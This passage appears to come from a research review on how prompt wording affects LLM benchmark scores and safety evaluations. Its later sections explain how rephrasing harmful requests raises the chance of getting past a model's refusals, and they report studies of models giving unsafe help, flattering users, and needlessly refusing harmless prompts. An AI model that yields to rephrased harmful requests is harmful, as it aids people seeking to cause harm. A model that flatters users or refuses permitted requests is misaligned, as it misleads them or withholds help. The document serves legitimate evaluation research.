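On IMDB, every model was 95% to 97% accurate and was steady on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also examined ToRR, an existing benchmark of questions about tables, and found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and steadiness across its datasets.

Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic. A model with perfect accuracy must be perfectly steady. At lower accuracy, the share of items that a model always gets right cannot exceed its average accuracy. A model with 45% accuracy can therefore be steady on more than 45% of items only if it gives the same wrong answer all 24 times on some items.

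Ashury-Tahan and colleagues try to allow for this with a random baseline, which assumes that each of the 24 attempts succeeds independently, with a probability equal to the model's accuracy. At 97% accuracy, the chance of 24 successes is 0.97²⁴, or 48%, and at 80% it is less than 1%. The real models were much steadier than this baseline predicts. But the baseline also assumes that every item is equally difficult. A model that always got the same 80% of items right and always missed the rest would far exceed the baseline simply because the test mixed easy and hard items. Beating the baseline therefore doesn't show that competence makes a model steady.

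A model can also be steady because it does the task badly. On FinQA, the part of ToRR about financial reports, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest steadiness score. ToRR measures steadiness by how much the score on each item varies, so a model that fails every time counts as steady.

The figure of 92.4% is also high largely because of the range of tasks. Average accuracy ran from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, and a trend can be strong over that range even if models differ widely on a single test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was steady on 78% of the items and the smaller one on 56%. Even with only 100 items, that 22-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On MMLU, the same two models were 6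 points apart in accuracy and 40 points apart in steadiness.

The main experiment included no closed models. The ToRR results include some, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but only from 2024. Zhang and colleagues' results on current models show a weaker link between accuracy and stability. Of the eight models tested on MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest accuracy when no text was added (81.7%), but also the second-highest instability.

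Training can raise accuracy and instability together. Zhang and colleagues compared two open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Gemma-4-12B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. For Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose by about one point and worst-tail degradation by 7.6 points. The tests added 1,000 tokens of text and measured the probability each model gave to the correct option. If post-training made the models more confident, a change of answer would change that probability more, which may account for some of the increase in degradation.

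Other evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. Faghih and colleagues found that, among six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were more accurate and steadier, and that letting the models reason improved both. Competence seems to explain much of why models are steadier on easy tasks than on hard ones. It is less useful for predicting which of two similarly accurate models will be steadier, so testers still have to measure that.

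*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports an extreme case in a medical model that reads images. The model was 78.7% accurate on PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays, but rewording the question flipped 74% of its predictions. Further training aimed at this problem cut the flip rate to 13%. Only 10 of the 114 remaining flips came from rewordings that had changed the question's meaning.

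## What a benchmark score can claim

Suppose a developer announces that model A scored 84% on a test and model B scored 82%. Most readers will conclude that A is better at the task. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. A's recorded score is higher than B's on the same items, with the same template.
2. The scoring method recognises right answers equally well from both models.
3. The template favours neither model.
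4. The gap is too large to come from rerun noise or from the choice of items.
5. The items represent the task.

Prompt sensitivity can make the premise about the template false. A template that raises or lowers both scores by the same amount favours neither model. Let g(t) be A's score minus B's score with template t. The template ranks the models correctly if g(t) has the same sign as the average of g over all the templates a tester might reasonably have used. It also gives the right size of lead if g(t) is close to that average. The reversals that Sclar and colleagues found with FormatSpread, and the changes of order in Brittlebench, are reasons to check this premise before relying on it.

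### How often a new wording changes the ranking

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models from 2023 or earlier on 39 tasks, using about 6.5 million prompts. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the instructions and people removed the faulty versions, leaving roughly 175 to 240 templates per task. For the other 14, people wrote 7 to 12 templates per task.

Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. W is 1 if every template gives the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. With this many templates, it almost equals the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. Small edits could help one model and hurt a closely related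 one. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of Flan-T5-XL by 46.

The most striking reversals in the paper are extreme cases. On one task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one template and ninth with another, but Mizrahi and colleagues picked the two templates that agreed least, out of more than 15,000 possible pairs. They ran each template on only 100 items, so a few changed answers could reorder models with similar scores.

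Scoring probably also explains some of the disagreement. When a question asked which of two words was longer, putting quotation marks around the words raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 4% to 70%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 4% again suggests that replies were misread. The rankings agreed better on the 15 harder tasks, and only those tasks had prompts that included an example of the expected answer format.

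In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) varied five parts of the prompt together: the instruction, the option labels, the separator between options, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. This gave more than 6,500 versions of each of 7,800 multiple-choice items. They collected 250 million answers, mostly from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

One of these models, OLMoE, scored from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, depending on the prompt. But some versions of the prompt put the correct option first on every item, and others put it last. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% when the correct one came first and 0% when it came last, so this range may mostly reflect a tendency to choose one position.

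The effects of single changes are more informative. The choice of instruction moved Mistral-7B's accuracy by 8 points, averaged over everything else. OLMoE did best with Greek letters as option labels, while Mistral-7B did better with two other kinds of label. Choosing Greek letters would have given OLMoE a slight advantage. Habba and colleagues report that rankings also changed but give no rank correlation.

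Kostić and colleagues tested 23 newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reworded the items instead of the template. Besides MMLU, they used SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and AMEGA, where it answers open-ended questions about medical cases. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

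| Test | Average loss, synonyms | Average loss, sentence structure | τ, synonyms | τ, sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (% correct) | 7.7 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap, out of 100) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Twenty-three models form 253 pairs. A τ of 0.98 means about 3 of those pairs changed order, and a τ of 0.87 means about 16 did.

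Scores fell most on MMLU, but the ranking barely changed. The models' original scores ranged from 13% to 86%, so most were too far apart to change rank. Questions that the synonyms damaged, like the one about Maslow, also tend to lower every model's score by about the same amount.

Kostić and colleagues' conclusion that leaderboards are brittle on complex tasks seems too strong, because most of the movement was probably between models with similar scores. For example, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD when synonyms replaced some of the words. By one of the study's measures, the models in 8th to 14th place had all scored between 93.4 and 94.1 out of 100 on the original items.

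A model with a large lead on a benchmark can keep it across many prompt templates. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest overall score with every one. But within a single one of MMLU's 57 subjects, most models' accuracy varied by about 10 points on average across the templates, so one template is less reliable for choosing the best model for law or chemistry.

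### A two-point lead

An invented example shows how often a change of template can reverse a lead. Model A leads model B by an average of 2 points across all reasonable templates. Each model's score varies independently from template to template, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83 points. Model B scores higher when the gap falls below zero, which is 2/2.83, or about 0.71, standard deviations below its average. If the scores are normally distributed, this happens with about 24% of templates.

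If the tester averages over 20 templates, the standard deviation of the gap shrinks by a factor of √20, to 0.63 points. The gap would then have to move more than three standard deviations from its mean to reverse, which has a probability of about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,300.

Testers normally give both models the same templates. This helps if a template that suits A also tends to suit B, since the two scores then rise and fall together. If ρ is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the gap is

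$$\sigma_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{2^2 + 2^2 - 2\rho \cdot 2 \cdot 2}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 2 points, and a single template reverses the order 16% of the time. Real correlations may well be lower, since Maia Polo and colleagues found no strong agreement across models on which templates worked best in any MMLU subject.

Adding templates cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. If the test has 1,000 items and exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of them, the choice of items alone gives the gap a standard error of about √(0.10/1000), or 1 point. The table gives the chance that a new test of the same kind would put B ahead.

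| Assumption | One template | Average over 20 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scores, items ignored | 24% | 0.08% |
| Correlation of 0.5, items ignored | 16% | under 0.001% |
| Independent scores, items included | 25% | 5% |
| Correlation of 0.5, items included | 19% | 3% |

With one template, the items hardly affect the result, because the template causes most of the uncertainty. With 20 templates, the items cause most of it, so the tester would gain more from adding items than templates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested generalised linear mixed models as a way to estimate uncertainty, using data from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. This method can treat differences in item difficulty as random variation, and it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

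### Best, average or worst score

The best way to summarise a model's scores across several templates depends on what the reader wants to know. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best score to a company that will build a model into one product. The company controls the template, so it can search for a good one. The best score also suits readers who want to know what a model can do when someone prompts it well.

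The highest of many scores is partly luck, however, so the tester should choose the template on one set of items and report its score on another, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise. Habba and colleagues simulated searches with limited budgets and found that choosing the best value for each part of the prompt separately usually worked better than copying the prompt with the highest observed score. The average score for each value draws on many more answers than any complete prompt's score, so luck affects it less.

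The average score is a better guide to what ordinary users get, because they phrase requests in many ways and do not search for the best one. But it describes their results only if the sampled wordings, such as templates written by GPT-3.5, affect the model about as much as users' own phrasing does.

The difference between best and average can be large. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B shared the highest best score, at 74%, but their averages were 17% and 15%. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score for products with many uses:

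$$\text{combined} = \text{best} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\bigr)$$

Falcon-7B gets 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. A model with a best score of 60% and an average of 55% would get 0.57 and rank well above Falcon-7B, despite its lower best score.

The **worst score** is useful for judging reliability when one bad wording could do harm. However, it tends to fall as the tester tries more templates, just as the spread tends to widen. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore use quantiles, which do not have this tendency. They use the 5% quantile, the score that about 95% of templates exceed, to represent what someone unfamiliar with prompting might get. The median represents typical performance, and the 95% quantile represents what an expert could achieve.

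Even the lowest score over templates can hide unreliable answers, because it is still an average over items. In the earlier example with four items and four wordings, the lowest score was 50%, but the model got only one of the four items right with all four wordings. If a user needs a correct answer however they phrase the question, the relevant figure is 25%.

### Estimating many scores from few runs

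Running 100 templates on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would take 1.4 million answers. Maia Polo and colleagues' PromptEval method estimates all 100 scores from about 2% of those answers, the same number needed to run two templates in full.

The program begins by spreading the answers evenly across templates and items. At each step, it pairs one of the least-used templates with one of the least-used items, avoiding pairs it has already tried. It therefore tries every template with some of the items, and every item with some of the templates.

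Next, the program fits a statistical model from educational testing. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each template i has a number θᵢ for how well it works, and each item j has a number βⱼ for how hard it is. The probability of a right answer is

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Suppose one template has θ = 1 and another has θ = 0. Their probabilities of producing a right answer are 88% and 73% on an easy item with β = −1, and 27% and 12% on a hard item with β = 2. The program finds the values of θ and β that best fit the collected answers, which takes a few seconds on a laptop. More elaborate versions also use a description of each template, such as an embedding or whether it contains a colon, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones. These versions generally gave the best estimates.

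The program then fills in the missing answers with their predicted probabilities. If J is the number of items, its estimate of template i's score is

$$\hat{S}_i = \frac{1}{J}\left[\sum_{j\ \text{run}} Y_{ij} + \sum_{j\ \text{not run}} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat\theta_i - \hat\beta_j)}}\right]$$

Sorting the 100 estimates gives the median and the other quantiles. On three benchmarks, this method was much more accurate than averaging the answers available for each template. Estimating the median required the fewest answers, while estimating the 5% and 95% quantiles usually required more. The advantage over simple averaging was smaller when there were only 20 templates.

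Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of templates and items grow, but they assume that the statistical model is correct. In the formula above, a template with a higher θ is better on every item, which conflicts with evidence that changing the wording often helps on some items and hurts on others. The estimated score can still be close, because these errors partly cancel over many items, but the predictions are a poor guide to which individual answers will flip. The method also takes the set of templates as given. If all 100 are unlike anything that people write, the estimates will be precise but won't show how the model performs on the prompts people do write.

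### Whether it is worth the cost

One objection to testing many wordings is that it costs too much. Habba and colleagues put the cost of creating their collection with small models at more than $25,000 in rented computing. Running a leading model on thousands of prompts per item would cost far more.

A tester who wants only the average score across templates needs no extra runs, because the tester can draw a template at random for each of the 1,000 items. Mizrahi and colleagues used random paraphrases this way to estimate averages for OpenAI's models, although they repeated the process 20 times. A comparison between two models stays fair if both get the same template on each item. With 20 templates, however, each template gets only about 50 answers, too few to measure its own score well. PromptEval helps with that problem but takes the equivalent of two to four ordinary runs.

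The other objection is that strong models are now so steady that extra templates add little. For large leads this is often right. If s is the standard deviation of each model's score across templates, d is the lead, and the scores are independent, then keeping the chance of a reversal near 2% takes about

$$k = \frac{8s^2}{d^2}$$

templates. GPT-4.1's average spread of 3.2 points over ten formats, which Seleznyov and colleagues measured, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 point. With that much variation, one template is enough to confirm a lead of 5 points, but a 1-point lead needs eight and a half-point lead needs 32.

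Strong models often have similar scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separated the top models well. On such a benchmark, a template effect too small to matter to users could still change which model ranks first.

A more capable model is also not necessarily steadier. In Kostić and colleagues' data, larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on the reworded MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Part of this is a floor effect, since the smallest models were already scoring near or below chance. On SQuAD and AMEGA, the larger models lost less.

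Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic working as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions. The agents often coped with technical faults such as timeouts but could still fail when someone reworded an instruction. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The comment gives no separate figure for rewording, so it supports checking for the problem but doesn't show how large it is.

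A tester can check whether a comparison between two models needs more templates by running both on the same handful and seeing how much the gap between their scores varies. If one model always leads by several points, more templates are unlikely to change the ranking. If the lead switches from one model to the other, the tester needs either more templates or a more modest claim.

### What evaluators and developers report

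In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues pointed out that the reports introducing LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose the instruction templates behind their scores. Withholding a template can be reasonable, because a published template may leak into later training data. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether another template would change the result.

Benchmark studies generally report uncertainty poorly. A review of 445 articles about benchmarks, cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide and said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

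That draft mentions checks of sensitivity to the prompt and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, which can shift the results. The researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to go further and recommend that reports include how performance changes when testers systematically reword prompts. They also wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement rather than an optional setting.

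*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators, gives the most detailed official advice on choosing prompts. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. The guide advises evaluators to score all models in the same way, but to decide whether to give them the same prompt based on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, an evaluator may tune the prompt for each one, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities.

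Tuning can fit the prompt too closely to the test items. The network therefore suggests dividing the items into three sets: 2 to 5 items for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the final set while they tune. They should also record the prompt templates, the settings they tried and discarded, and their reasons for the final choice. To summarise the results, the network recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk.

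Following this advice would make a score much easier to interpret, but would not by itself show how much the score depends on the template. The network recommends several trials per item to measure variation in sampling, but repeated trials of one prompt measure only rerun noise. An evaluator could follow that recommendation with a single template and report a narrow margin of error, even if another template would have moved the score by several points. The evaluator could avoid this by varying the template across the trials, which needs no more model calls, and publishing the templates with the average score and a low quantile.

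## How steady refusals are when a request is reworded

A model's refusal rate, like its average accuracy, can stay the same across wordings while the outcome on individual requests changes. Suppose models A and B each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests in each of ten wordings, so a test that uses only one wording gives both the same score. Model A complies with the same ten requests every time, while Model B complies with a different ten in each wording, so someone who tried all ten wordings could get Model B's help with every request.

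### From one rewording to fifty

If each rewording of a request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a model, the chance that at least one of k rewordings does so is

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

If a model refuses each rewording of a request 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets an answer is about 10% for ten rewordings, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. A 99% refusal rate therefore offers little protection against someone who keeps rephrasing.

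In practice, a model's failures on different wordings of the same request are correlated. Some requests are closer than others to what the model will accept, so a model that fails on one wording is more likely to fail on another. The table shows how much this matters. In every row, the model fails on 1% of all reworded requests.

| How the failures are distributed | Requests with at least one failure in 50 rewordings |
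|---|---|
| 1% of requests fail in every rewording, the rest never | 1% |
| 10% of requests have a 10% chance of failing in each rewording, the rest never fail | 10% |
| Every request has an independent 1% chance in each rewording | 39% |
| No request fails more than once | 50% |

A tester cannot determine from the refusal rate alone which row is closest to the truth. The tester has to try the same requests in several wordings and track each request separately.

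### Five wordings of 370 requests

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested how steady refusals are using 370 harmful requests from two public collections. They prepared four rewordings of each request and sent the originals and rewordings, 1,850 prompts in all, to each of five models from 2024 and 2025 at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the five, judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it gave usable harmful help.

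The models' average rates changed little across the five wordings, with refusals ranging from 75% to 82% and unsafe compliance from 8% to 13%. Zhou and colleagues also compared each rewording with the standard wording in each model. Of these 20 comparisons, only six showed a statistically significant change in unsafe compliance, and five of those were decreases. The tests could detect only fairly lopsided changes, so they may have missed smaller effects. No rewording was the most dangerous for every model.

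The outcomes on individual requests varied much more. The table gives percentages of the 370 harmful requests, except in the last column, which covers 250 harmless prompts.

| Model | Unsafe in the standard wording | Unsafe in the worst single wording | Unsafe in any of the five | Newly unsafe | Harmless prompts newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
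| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

A request is newly unsafe if the model handled it safely in the standard wording but gave unsafe help in at least one rewording. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests were newly unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 48 such requests, or 15% of those it handled safely in the standard wording.

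Some responses went from unsafe to safe, which kept the averages down. With one rewording, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe compliance fell from 14.9% to 6.5%, so at least 31 of its responses must have changed this way.

Rewording a request changed whether a model refused more often than it changed whether the reply was safe. For 39% of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused some wordings but not others, and for the two GPT models the share was 15% to 18%. These shares are larger than those for safety because a reply that does not refuse may still contain nothing useful to someone who wants to cause harm. With one rewording, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 13 percentage points fewer requests than with the standard wording, but its unsafe compliance fell by almost half, so a tester who counted only refusals would have wrongly concluded that the model had become less safe.

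### Whether the extra failures come from the wording

Zhou and colleagues report that the number of requests that fail in at least one of five wordings exceeds the number that fail in the worst single wording by 3.3 to 12.9 points, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. This is weak evidence that wording affects refusals, because the combined total includes every failure in the worst wording and so can never be smaller. It becomes larger as soon as one request fails only in some other wording. Five runs of an identical prompt would also produce a gap if the outcomes varied at random.

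In a stronger check for random variation, the researchers ran the standard wording five times at temperature 0 on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 and combined the results as they had for the reworded requests. Neither model gave a newly unsafe reply to any of the 370 requests, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies differed in their text. With no cases in 370, the true rate is probably below 1%. Rewording produced rates of 9.2% and 6.2% in these models, so random variation explains very little of the effect in them. The researchers did not run this check on the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed the largest effect.

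Zhou and colleagues also calculate the share of requests that would have had a failure in at least one wording if failures in different wordings were independent. They get 26% to 58%, depending on the model, compared with the 12% to 28% observed, which confirms that failures cluster on the same requests. They offer this as further evidence that the effect does not come from sampling five times. But random failures would also cluster if some requests were close to the model's limit and others were not, so it is the reruns that rule out noise.

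A rewording might also change the intent of a request. The judge rated the original intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of cases for three of the rewordings and in 82% for the fourth. Counting only the cases with preserved intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's union from 27.8% to 25.9% and left GPT-4o-mini's and DeepSeek-V3's unchanged. But the same judge also rated the replies, so its mistakes could affect both sets of ratings.

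Judges can disagree about what counts as unsafe help. On a sample of 185 replies, Claude's labels for unsafe compliance agreed with one human annotator's with a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement with GPT-4o, on a different sample, was lower, at 0.67. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judge models' results had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. The choice of judge therefore affects a count of requests that newly get unsafe help more than a count of those newly refused.

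On average, one wording revealed 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five wordings, and three revealed 85%. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing roughly three wordings, but warn that these percentages describe only their own set. Five wordings reveal 100% by definition, and a sixth might reveal more failures. Three of their four rewordings came from similar tools, so a more varied set could well have revealed more, and no sample of wordings can replace a formal guarantee.

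### Flips on harmless requests

The 250 harmless prompts came from XSTest, the set of contrast pairs. Each model answered the standard wording but refused at least one rewording for 6% to 18% of these prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, this share was more than twice the share of harmful requests whose responses became unsafe after rewording.

The sizes of the two effects are not strictly comparable. The harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics, and Zhou and colleagues report no reruns for the harmless ones. XSTest's prompts are also designed to look unsafe, so responses to everyday requests would probably flip less often. But the results suggest that rewording makes models' behaviour less predictable in both directions, rather than simply weakening their refusals. If so, making a model more cautious overall would not solve the problem, because its response would still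 depend on the wording.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) looked only at harmless requests in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* Their dataset, ParaGuard, has about 10,000 prompts, made by rewording 2,000 originals. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of them, but Mistral's confusion rate was 41% and Qwen's was 0.4%. The confusion rate measures how often a model's refusals contradict its treatment of similar prompts. Anonto and colleagues conclude that models can refuse equally often but differ greatly in how consistently they refuse.

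The conclusion is plausible, but the confusion rate does not show how many rewordings of a refused prompt the model accepted. For each refused prompt, the software finds the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. It then scores how differently the model processed the refused and accepted texts, based on their token embeddings and on how predictable each text was to the model. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose scores average at least 0.75.

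The cutoff also exaggerates the difference between the two models. Mistral's scores averaged 0.737 and Qwen's 0.670, with little variation around either average, so many of Mistral's scores were just above the 0.75 cutoff and almost none of Qwen's were. A more direct measure would have been the share of original requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Anonto and colleagues also identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry", a method that missed most of the softer refusals when Zhou and colleagues tried it.

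### Requests that could serve either purpose

Dual-use requests are ones that a person could make for either a legitimate or a harmful reason. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 such requests, each in five wordings. On average, models gave safe replies to all five wordings for 53% of the requests, unsafe replies to all five for 21%, and a mixture for 25%.

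A refusal is often the wrong response to a dual-use request, so Uppaal and colleagues scored each reply for harmfulness and helpfulness. Replies that stayed on the requested topic but gave only general information were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers and 19% for replies that first turned the request into a safer task. A tester who counted refusals, or who assumed that general answers were safe, would have missed many unsafe replies.

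They also measured how much the usefulness of replies varied across the five wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1 where unsafe replies score 0. For GPT-5.4, the average gap between the most and least useful reply was 0.27, but only 0.08 among safe replies. Most of its variation therefore came from switching between safe and unsafe replies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gaps were 0.32 and 0.23, so usefulness varied considerably even among its safe replies.

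A model can give an unsafe reply even when it recognises the risk. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked that model what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had given neither when responding to the prompts directly.

Random variation probably explains some of the 25% of sets that were mixed. Fifteen of the 20 models ran at their default temperature, and Uppaal and colleagues report no reruns of identical prompts. If a model had a 10% chance of replying unsafely to any wording, one reply to each of five wordings would produce a mixed set 41% of the time, even though the wording had no effect. The judge was also least accurate on dual-use requests, where it tended to rate replies as less harmful than people did.

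### Why one study found flips on reruns

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, reran prompts without rewording them. The experiment used 876 harmful prompts and four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A random seed is a number that sets the software's random draws. A judge model labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying.

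Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, got more than one label. Much of this variation came from the higher temperatures, but even at temperature 0, where seeds should make no difference, 5% to 12% of the prompts flipped. Zhou and colleagues found no flips in unsafe compliance when they reran prompts at temperature 0.

Larsen counts a change from refusing to partly complying as a flip, but Zhou and colleagues record a change only if one reply gives usable harmful help and another does not. When Larsen counted partial compliance as full compliance, the average flip rate over all temperatures fell from 25% to 18%. Counting it as refusal instead lowered the rate from 25% to 11%.

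Larsen's judge also added noise. It ran at its default temperature, while the judge in the other study ran at 0. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of them, so at least 9 of that model's 81 flips came from the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened for only 1 prompt out of 643.

The studies also used different requests. Requests involving copyrighted text were by far the least stable in Larsen's set, and Zhou and colleagues' four categories (physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing) do not include them. This fits the idea that models are least consistent when it is unclear whether they should refuse.

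Rounding differences can change a model's text even at temperature 0. They probably account for some of Larsen's flips, but they cannot alone explain the gap between the studies, because DeepSeek-V3's safety labels never changed even though its text changed on almost every rerun. Different text leads to a different label only if the model was already close to giving a different kind of response, which may be true more often of small models. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

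The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) ran 90 safety prompts 100 times each at temperature 0. GPT-OSS 20B's failure rate was 1.3% when only harmful replies counted, and 7.8% when incoherent replies and replies that neither helped nor clearly refused counted too.

Broadwater treats the runs as independent trials and says this is only an approximation. If 1.3% of replies are harmful, 100,000 replies to similar prompts will contain about 1,300 harmful ones on average, whether or not the failures cluster. But the chance that a particular request will ever get a harmful reply depends heavily on clustering, just as it does with rewordings.

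The best way to use a limited number of test runs depends on the temperature. In Larsen's data, a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label across five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. So at temperature 0 a tester would usually learn more from trying a new wording than from repeating a run, while at higher temperatures each wording needs several runs.

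### Alignment tests beyond refusal

Rate and steadiness also come apart in tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open-weight models personal dilemmas and opinionated statements in eight versions. One version was neutral, six added a line about the user's feelings or views, and one told the model to judge independently. If a model is sycophantic in m of the eight versions, the share of pairs of versions with different outcomes is

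$$\frac{m(8-m)}{28}$$

This measure is 0 if the model always or never flatters the user, and peaks at 57% when the versions split four to four. Huang and colleagues found that some models flattered users often but consistently, while others did so at a moderate rate in the neutral version and changed a great deal when the user added a social cue.

Many of these changes depended more on what the user conveyed than on the exact words. A request for reassurance raised agreement with unsupported statements by 22 percentage points, and two other ways of asking for reassurance raised it by an average of 20. An instruction to judge independently lowered agreement by 20 points, or by 18 when reworded. The eight versions do not all mean the same thing, so the changes do not purely reflect sensitivity to wording. A model should probably respond to an instruction to judge independently, but a request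 for reassurance gives it no new evidence about whether the statement is true.

Factual questions provide a cleaner test because a user's opinion cannot change the right answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports results for 14 models on 42,000 such questions. Users' opinions influenced every model, but a model's readiness to follow an opinion was distinct from its sensitivity to how the user expressed it.

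A small exploratory experiment in 2026 tested 14 models for sycophancy, honesty and attempts at persuasion, using 26 variations of each prompt. The variations ranged from formatting changes and typing errors to changes of tone and framing. More capable models were not clearly steadier, and larger changes to a prompt did not reliably have larger effects. Hypothetical framing consistently raised sycophancy. The increase was smaller in more capable models, but that trend depended mostly on a few weak models.

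The researchers also compared how much scores changed when a prompt was reworded with how much they changed when the original was run again. On the sycophancy test, rewording changed nearly every model's score more than rerunning did. The same was true of most models on the honesty and persuasion tests, but less clearly. The researchers used only two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, so the results may not hold for other prompts. They also ran each variation only four times. On the honesty and persuasion tests, where each reply was marked pass or fail, one different reply changed a score by 25 percentage points. The sycophancy test used a continuous scale, which may be why the effect of wording was easier to see there.

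## What a certificate of refusal would guarantee

Calling a model's refusals reliable could mean three things. The weakest is a clean test, in which testers looked for a wording that gets harmful help and found none. A stronger claim is a rate bound, an upper limit on how often the model fails on wordings from a stated source, such as random typing errors or the output of one paraphrasing program. The strongest is a certificate, a proof that no wording within a stated distance of the original request makes the model fail. The certified radius is the largest number of edits for which the proof holds.

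When a test finds no successful attack, the search may have missed one. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran automated attacks against a system that randomly alters its input. The attacks failed about 80% of the time, but the researchers think the system's true resistance was far lower, because the randomness also hampered the search.

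### The rule of three

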